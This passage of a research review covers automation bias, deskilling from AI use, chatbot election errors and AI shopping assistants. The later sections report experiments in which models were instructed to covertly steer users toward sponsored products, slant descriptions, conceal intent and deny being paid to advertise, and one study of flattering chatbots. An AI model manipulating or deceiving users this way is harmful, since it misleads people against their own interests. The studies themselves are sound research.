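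Researchers also chose very different error rates. The AI was wrong in about 20% of cases in most of the six settings, 30% in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and 52% in the pilot with nurses and physicians. Participants in the pilot accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations, even with feedback after every one. Professionals who adjusted well to a system's reliability would follow the worst system least. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but there is no sign in these results that professionals reliably work out how good a system is.

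### Officials and judges

A pilot or doctor often finds out soon afterwards that a decision was wrong. An official who refuses a benefit may never find out.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed a prediction about as often whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

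The last experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made civil servants more careful, or only more careful about how they answered such a survey. The experiments can't show how officials behaved before it.

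Judges often depart from automated advice. Many American courts use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider such a score and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study of the state that about 90% of defendants would have gone free without paying if judges had followed the recommendations, but only 29% did. Judges therefore overrode at least two thirds of the recommendations for release. They changed their decisions at first, then gradually moved back towards their old habits.

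A judge who overrides an algorithm's score may know something the score leaves out, such as what a defendant said in court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined whether judges' overrides in bail cases improved their decisions. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10% did better.

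Overrides can also bring back the prejudice that a score was meant to limit. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. This resembles selective adherence, although court records don't show what the judges were thinking. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that people are using their discretion well.

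### What carries over to daily practice

Automated advice is wrong far more often in laboratory experiments than it usually is at work. Taib and colleagues chose 60 cases so that the AI was wrong on 28, whereas fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have cancer. Suppose that 8 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer and that the AI misses one of those cancers. If deferring to the AI lowers a reader's chance of catching that cancer from 71% to 39%, readers will miss about one more cancer for every 3,000 women screened.

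In real screening, AI also helps radiologists find cancers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and the AI cut their reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. These results already include any harm from deference, so the benefits outweighed it in that programme. But the trial tested the screening process as a whole, so it can't show how often radiologists followed a wrong suggestion.

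Rare errors may also be harder to catch. Someone who sees the AI fail in every third case has a reason to keep checking, but a radiologist may go weeks without seeing it miss a cancer and may stop paying close attention, as people did in the 1993 flight simulator study. Laboratory studies therefore probably exaggerate how many errors deference causes, but they may underestimate how likely people are to accept any given AI error.

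Some hospital staff accept wrong computer readings they could have corrected. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read heart traces in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

Staff at a Stockholm hospital, by contrast, gave an AI less weight than a colleague. The AI independently read the mammograms of about 55,000 women, alongside two radiologists. According to the trade publication DOTmed, clinicians called back 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. The staff treated the AI as one of three readers and discussed what to do next, a very different situation from working alone with a suggested answer.

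Good laboratory results can also mislead. Pesapane writes that American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of cancer-detection software, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. He blames this partly on how radiologists read mammograms when using the software, which tests of the software alone could not have shown.

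## Does deference become a habit, and does it weaken skill?

Researchers have not yet shown that deferring to AI becomes a habit, because hardly anyone has followed the same people for long enough. The evidence on skill is stronger. People who let AI do a task tend to learn less from the task, but findings conflict on whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have.

### What would count as a habit

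Psychologists define a habit as a response that a familiar context triggers with little deliberation, because the person has often repeated it there. Someone who opens a chatbot whenever an awkward email arrives, before thinking about a reply, may have formed a habit. Frequent use alone doesn't make something a habit, since an accountant may use a spreadsheet every day and still decide each time that it is the right tool.

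Habits usually take weeks or months to form. Lally and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 people to repeat a simple behaviour every day in the same situation, such as eating fruit with lunch. The behaviour took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it would get, with individual times ranging from 18 to 254 days. Most experiments on automated advice last less than an hour, so they can show that people defer but not that deferring has become automatic.

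A habit can also outlast the reasons for it. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much whether it was fresh or stale, although they disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, even people with the habit ate less when the popcorn was stale.

A similar test for automated advice would follow the same people for months, then make the advice worse and tell them so. If they kept following it in their usual setting, that would be good evidence of a habit. If they weren't told, they might reasonably keep following it because it had been good before. Researchers could also withdraw the advice and see whether people still try to use it.

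In Stevenson's study, the closest thing to a long record of the same decision-makers, however, Kentucky judges drifted back towards their old habits instead of forming a new habit of deferring to risk scores.

### How often people ask

Surveys show that many people consult chatbots, but the figures are easy to misreport. The NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. That would be about 21% of all adults. States United's *AI and Elections* gives a figure about twice as high, at roughly four in ten adults. Unless the two reports are citing different surveys, one of them has the wrong denominator.

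A 2024 poll by the research organisation KFF found that about one in six American adults used chatbots at least monthly for health information or advice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that 5.7% of messages concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care, and 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week at the time, so 1.9% is about 340 million messages.

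People can ask for advice without deferring to it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, prepared to vote in a school board election by uploading an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asking an AI which candidate most closely matched his views. He chose the evidence and the standard for judging it, so this was closer to cognitive offloading than to letting a chatbot pick a candidate. A survey would count both kinds of use as using AI to decide how to vote.

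### What people hand over to Claude

The most detailed evidence on delegation comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models screen and rate the conversations. In tests, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels.

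Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. For actions, they rated the potential as mild if someone asks "should I send this now?" but keeps the decision, moderate if someone regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions, and severe if someone hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

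A separate rating covered reliance and dependency. Its mild level includes habitual checking or discomfort without the AI, and its severe level means someone can't function without it. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the AI rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
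| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The first figure is about 9.5% in Anthropic's chart.

These rates are shares of conversations, not of people. If everyone has the same number of conversations, a rate of 1 in 113 could mean that every user hands over significant decisions about once in every 113 conversations. It could also mean that one user in 100 does so in nearly nine conversations out of ten, and the other 99 never do. Only the second pattern would suggest a habit. Sharma and colleagues didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so they can't tell which pattern produced the rate.

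People usually asked for the advice they got, with questions such as "what should I do", and they accepted complete scripts for messages to partners and relatives. About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that someone had acted against their own values. Often the sign was that they said they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a message may not return to the chat to say so.

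Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted against their values, but low ratings are expected there because the researchers identified those cases partly by looking for regret.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the topics where it was most frequent, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. People may have become more dependent, but the sample may also have changed. Different people may have been giving ratings, or users may have had fewer basic errors to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

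### Wrong answers about voting

People who routinely ask a chatbot will also ask it things it often gets wrong. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, researchers put common voter questions to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

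The error rate varied widely by product. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's website. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. That figure is higher than 13.9%, possibly because it includes incomplete answers, which aren't necessarily wrong.

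No voters took part in the nonprofit's test, so it can't show how many people wrong answers would mislead. If everyone acted on the answers without checking, at most about 6 in 100 would be misled. Someone who asks a chatbot out of habit may not look up the deadline on an official website, though doing so would be a sensible policy because it takes a minute and a mistake could keep them from voting.

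### Satellite navigation

In *Wayfinding with a GPS-based mobile navigation system* (2008), Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk unfamiliar routes with a satellite navigation device, with a paper map, or after being shown the way. People with the device walked further and stopped more often than both other groups. They also drew less accurate sketch maps than people who had been shown the route. The device users learned less about the route, but this doesn't show that they became worse at finding their way in general.

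In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) looked for a lasting decline in skill. They tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory. The heavier users didn't rate their sense of direction as worse, which is some evidence against the explanation that people with a poor sense of direction use it more. Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime. Following the same people is the right design, but the retest can't establish the cause because it was small and the drivers chose how much to use satellite navigation.

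### Endoscopists with and without AI

The most widely discussed study of skill loss among AI users concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

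Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. After that, the doctors used AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

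The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused it. The study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same period. The doctors also did more examinations after AI was introduced, 1,382 in total compared with 795 before, so they may have been more rushed. Even when they used AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Weaker skills could lower the rates both with and without AI, but so could a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas. Sánchez classes the result as a signal for further research.

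A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than those in which the doctor found an adenoma.

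| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. Experienced doctors' results from examinations before and after AI, unadjusted for differences between patients, are consistent with anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two. The trial therefore can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

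The effect on the inexperienced doctors is even harder to judge. Their examinations before and after AI were about 17 months apart on average. They would normally have improved in that time, so an unchanged rate could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that those who trained with AI later did better on measures of quality.

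Timing may explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a study in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on. If the Polish doctors also did this when AI was off, they may have had a bad habit rather than a lost skill, but this is a guess because nobody tracked their eyes.

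Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people without AI at regular intervals and calculating

drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests

They have tried the measure only in a computer simulation. Applied to these two studies, it gives a loss of about 2 percentage points a month for the Polish doctors and 0.1 for the experienced Norwegian ones. The measure doesn't identify the cause of a change, so a fair test also needs a similar group that never uses AI.

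### Learning while AI does the work

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence about people who are still learning. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students practised with or without AI, then took an exam unaided. Students whose chatbot could give them answers scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Students whose chatbot guided them without giving away the solution scored 127% higher in practice and did no worse in the exam. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to what students had learned.

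Adults learning at work can also learn less when AI helps them. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools, some with AI and some without. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Developers who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

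These students and developers missed some of the practice that would have built the skill, rather than losing a skill they already had. AI doesn't always have this effect. Tsipursky mentions a field study in which inexperienced employees seem to have kept what they learned with AI's help.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave some participants AI help with tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, then took it away. After about ten minutes with AI, these participants did worse alone and gave up more often than those given no AI help.

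Liu and colleagues think that people who used the chatbot had come to expect immediate answers and so were less willing to struggle with a problem. The people without it had also just spent those ten minutes practising, which may explain part of the difference. Ten minutes is too short for an adult to forget arithmetic. The experiments show an effect immediately after people lose the AI, and it could disappear within the hour. If it lasted or built up with daily use, it would matter a great deal for learning.

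### Brain recordings and surveys

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), one of the best-known studies of AI and thinking, can't show that anyone lost an ability. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided, in three sessions over several months. Those using ChatGPT had weaker connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

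Turner (2026), in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, reports that people who wrote with AI did worse once they lost it. This refers to a fourth session, when nine of the ChatGPT users wrote without it. It was their first unaided essay in the study, while the comparison group had already written three, so lack of practice could explain the difference. The weaker brain connections may also just mean that writing with ChatGPT takes less effort.

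Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking (correlation −0.68). The association is strong, but the survey measured both at about the same time, so it can't establish why they are linked. Using AI may weaken critical thinking, people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, or another factor, such as age or education, may affect both.

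Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work to describe 936 examples. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. They also described spending less effort on producing work and more on checking and adapting it. These self-reports can't show whether anyone's ability declined. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in the United States worried about losing skills through relying too much on AI, but this doesn't show whether their skills declined either.

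### When losing a skill does no harm

Losing a skill is harmless if the aid that replaces it is always available and works well. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation.

An aid can be worth having even if it isn't always available. Suppose that doctors find adenomas in *g* percentage points more examinations when AI is on, and in *l* points fewer when it is off because their skills have weakened. They then find more overall if

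share of examinations with AI > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 14.4 and 8.8 percentage points. If lost skill caused the whole 6-point fall in Poland, AI would have to be used in more than 29% of examinations to raise detection overall with the larger gain, or 41% with the smaller one. A hospital that used AI for every patient would exceed both thresholds.

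The Polish centres met both conditions, since they used AI in 53% of examinations after its introduction. Yet overall detection fell from 28.4% to 24.0%, because doctors did worse than before even with AI. An aid that works well in trials may not bring the same benefit in practice, and without that benefit nothing makes up for the lost skill.

Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Losing a signal may only make a driver late, but it may cause a ship's crew to run aground. Even 99% availability is not very reassuring if an aid tends to fail in emergencies.

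People may also need their own skill to notice that the aid has failed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Pilots need those skills to know when to take over. Similarly, a radiologist who can no longer find a cancer unaided can't catch one that the AI misses.

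For some personal decisions, people need the skill of deciding for themselves to judge the advice they get. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill is disempowering if people need it to see their situation accurately, to recognise what matters to them or to act on it. Someone who always asks a chatbot whether their partner is treating them badly may get good answers for years. But if they stop forming their own view, they can't tell when an answer is wrong for them, or when a new version gives worse advice.

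Hospitals can still rely on doctors who learned to find polyps before AI arrived. When those doctors retire, their replacements may have trained with AI from the start. In the Norwegian trial, only inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI, so hospitals have good reason to give it to them. But if inexperienced doctors never learn to find polyps without it, fewer doctors will be able to tell when it misses one.

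## Can a seller use an AI assistant to steer what people buy?

A seller can use an AI assistant to steer what people buy, at least for small purchases. When researchers told a chatbot to promote certain e-books, 61% of people chose one of them, compared with 27% when the chatbot only listed those books first. The ads that ChatGPT users saw in 2026 instead appeared below the answer, and shops have earned less per visit from these ads than from Google search ads.

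People who ask an assistant what to buy generally expect it to act in their interest. That expectation becomes a problem when a seller pays the assistant's provider. Suppose a shopper would be $30 better off with one vacuum cleaner, but the maker of another pays the provider $20 for every sale. If the shopper buys the second one on the assistant's recommendation, the provider gains $20 and the shopper loses $30 without knowing it. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post on the website of the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, describes the advertiser as a "second customer" and the one with the real money.

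Shoppers know that a salesperson wants to sell the shop's stock, so they can be wary of the advice. They may be less wary when a chatbot recommends a product, because it also helps them with homework and holiday plans, where it usually has nothing to sell.

### Where steering can enter

An assistant can favour a paying seller in four ways. It can include the seller's vacuum cleaner among the handful it shows from a catalogue of hundreds, put it first, or describe it more warmly than the others. It can also leave out a cheaper rival or a drawback of the sponsored model. Shoppers can disagree with a description more easily than they can notice a missing product.

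On a search page, ads usually have their own slots, so people can scroll past or block them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that in a chat, the same model answers the question, picks the products and describes them.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test by Wu and colleagues in which mild encouragement to favour a sponsor led most of 23 models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In the paper's own tests, a short request from the user for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models. These tests measured what models recommend, not whether anyone would have bought the more expensive ticket.

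*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reports an early experiment with people, in which a GPT-4 shopping assistant asked about their preferences and then subtly steered them towards one product. The steering significantly changed what they chose. The shopping was simulated, and the researchers called the experiment a proof of concept.

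### Choosing an e-book

Salvi and colleagues came closer to a real purchase. In January and February 2026 they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book. (Logistical problems later forced the researchers to pay them its price instead.)

The researchers' software picked one in five of the books at random and treated them as sponsored, though no publisher had paid. Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which showed books in a row that they could swipe through. In one chat condition, the sponsored book came first but the descriptions were neutral. In the other three, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose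 a sponsored book.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
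| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Placing sponsored books first on the search page had no significant effect. With the chatbot, placement raised the rate above 20%, but the 4.4-point difference from the search page was not significant. Moving from a search page to a chat therefore gave the sponsor little extra advantage by itself, though the published standard errors are compatible with a true difference of up to about ten points.

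Telling the model to persuade made a much larger difference. With the neutral chatbot, about 73% of people picked an unsponsored book. Assuming the other groups would otherwise have chosen the same way, persuasion moved nearly half of that 73% to a sponsored book, or about a fifth when the model had to hide its intent. The five models did not differ significantly from one another, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

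The experiment shows what these models can do when someone instructs them to sell, but not whether any company gives its shopping assistant such instructions. People also chose only among cheap books in one short session, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone buying a laptop would be free to check other sources and would have more reason to do so.

### What the chatbots wrote

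Salvi and colleagues compared how the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in the same conversation. When the models were told only to persuade, their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. They tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes more often, by 65 percentage points. Unsponsored books more often received caveats or warnings, by 55 points, and perfunctory descriptions, by 42 points. Outright false claims were rare, appearing 3 points more often for sponsored books.

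Caveats about unsponsored books had the strongest association with people choosing a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of the unsponsored books. Praise for sponsored books had no significant association, but nearly all of them received it, so there was little variation to test. These associations don't prove that the caveats changed anyone's mind, because the models chose their tactics as they went along. A model may have said less about the other books because the reader was already interested in a sponsored one.

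They do suggest that a fact-checker could miss much of the steering. A caveat about one thriller may be true, but a shopper gets a distorted comparison if the sponsored thriller has the same fault and the model doesn't mention it.

### Did people want the books?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had actually persuaded people, because participants who were just going along with the chatbot should have been more likely to take the money.

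People may have kept sponsored books just as often because they would have been equally happy with several of the books, rather than because they felt strongly about their choice. The sponsored books were picked at random from those that matched the reader's request, so they were probably about as suitable as the rest. The stakes were also low, since around two thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book they had just picked, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred $2.

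A real sponsor may pay for promotion because its product is worse or more expensive. The index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues is more worrying because its chatbot led some people to choose the worse fund.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion conditions. If about 35% had kept it at first, about one in seven of them changed their minds. The share fell by only 1.2 points among people who had used the search page, which could be chance. People seem to mind steering more when it comes from something they have been talking to. However, the share also fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, which hadn't tried to persuade anyone, so people may have been reacting partly to hearing about manipulation at all.

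### Who noticed

The detection score can mislead because it combines whether participants noticed any bias with how accurately they identified the sponsored books. Participants first said whether they had noticed bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their score was the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% reported bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

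The researchers suggest that people may have seen the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to a question about bias, so the score of 35.1% with labels doesn't mean that two thirds of them missed the word. Someone who thinks a labelled ad is fair could sensibly answer "no bias".

Low detection matters because fear of losing customers is one reason a provider might not steer them. Compared with placement alone, open persuasion added about 34 sponsored choices per 100 shoppers and about 13 people who noticed bias, after allowing for the roughly 10% who reported bias even with the neutral chatbot. On those figures, steering is profitable unless each person who notices costs the provider more than 2.7 times what it earns from a sponsored sale. Hiding the intent gives about 14 extra choices and 5 extra people who notice, nearly the same ratio. This calculation doesn't account for the chance that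 someone who notices is a journalist or a regulator.

### Ads inside the answer

A chatbot can also mention products when nobody has asked what to buy. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that identified each conversation's topic, inferred the user's interests and personality, and worked a relevant product into its replies. They gave 179 people a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads, running on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Participants used the chatbot for assigned tasks, such as planning a trip, and then used it freely.

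In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some assumed that the chatbot mentioned well-known companies because they were popular. Others thought the links were references, which may be why people rated GPT-4o's replies with unlabelled ads as more credible than its replies without ads. The chatbot wrote one person a cover letter that included a plug for the design tool Canva.

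About half of the people shown labelled ads didn't notice the label, and no more than four clicked on it. Around 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads instead, and one complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A link is therefore a poor place for the explanation in a product where people expect to get answers by asking.

The study measured opinions, not purchases, and only about 30 people used each combination of model and ads. The chatbot advertised at every relevant opportunity, an average of about eight times per conversation. A commercial product might advertise less often, which would make the ads less annoying but perhaps harder to spot.

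In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), Tang and Shin warn that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. The Fast Company Middle East version of their article adds that some participants said they had completely "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot. In the original paper, nine participants (5%) relied on it completely for their tasks. They could have been in any group, including those without ads. Another 28 said that it saved them time, which is closer to cognitive offloading.

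### Why a label may not help

Laws that require advertisers to label paid content are based on the assumption that people will discount advice if they know about a conflict of interest. Research on human advisers gave reasons to doubt this long before chatbots. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more if the person's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

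In a study by Cain and colleagues, advisers with an incentive to push people's estimates up gave inflated suggestions, and inflated them further when they had to disclose the incentive. People discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were less accurate with disclosure than without it. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading people once they have given fair warning.

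In the e-book experiment, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book even though the warning and the labels were on their screens. The models weren't exaggerating to compensate for the labels, since they wrote in much the same way without them. In some conversations, the model even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Labels may still be useful. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant, but the standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The researchers also tested the labelled chatbot about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, rather than randomly assigning people between the two. And because the software picked the sponsored books at random, a label gave people reason to distrust the description but not to expect a worse book. Distrust of the description is harder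 to act on, because a reader who knows that a paragraph is promotional still doesn't know what the model would have written about the other four books if it had been impartial.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger experiment on a different kind of influence, in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A label identifying the chatbot as AI made no difference. Labels that warned about the flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and did not change its influence on them. People who saw these warnings felt just as understood and cared for as those who saw none.

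### Deference or persuasion?

Someone might choose a sponsored book because the chatbot recommended it, or because the chatbot's description made it sound better than the others. The first is deference, but in the second case the reader is still judging, using material the seller selected. This difference affects the remedy, because making people think harder won't help much if they are already thinking carefully about a slanted comparison.

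The placement results provide little evidence about deference. The neutral chatbot put a sponsored book first but didn't recommend it, so people had no advice to defer to. The cleanest test of deference would have been a condition in which the model recommended a book without giving reasons, but Salvi and colleagues didn't include one.

Two of their results favour persuasion as the explanation. The warning made less difference than it should have if people had followed the chatbot mainly because they thought it was neutral. And when the model hid its intent, the effect shrank along with the differences in what it wrote, which statistically account for over 90% of the gap between open and hidden persuasion. The wording of the descriptions seems to have mattered more than the fact that a chatbot was giving advice. Jones and colleagues found something similar with science and logic questions,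 where a one-line answer changed far fewer minds than a conversation did.

Yet the readers did defer to the chatbot about what was in the books, because they couldn't look them up. A person who hates slow novels and rejects one because the chatbot calls it slow is applying their own taste to the chatbot's description. Shoppers often rely on advice in the same way, because they know what they want from a vacuum cleaner but not how long its battery lasts.

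The clearest evidence that people give weight to a bare recommendation comes from the investment experiments by Musso and Kappes. The chatbot that promoted index funds also argued for them, so the influence of its recommendation is mixed with that of its arguments. None of these studies has separated the two for products.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in the United States to adults on ChatGPT's free and low-cost Go plans, but not to people on more expensive plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out a rule of "answer independence", which means that ads do not influence the answers. OpenAI labels the ads and keeps them visually separate. It matches them to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to ads, but says that advertisers never see the chats. The ads had reached Europe by late August. TechRepublic's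 *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* notes that a chatbot "speaks with one voice", unlike a page of search results.

Advertisers compete for each slot in an auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. The winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the next bidder, and a more relevant ad can win with a lower bid. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model works out what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auction. So OpenAI does use a model's understanding of the conversation to sell, but only by choosing the ad, not by writing the answer.

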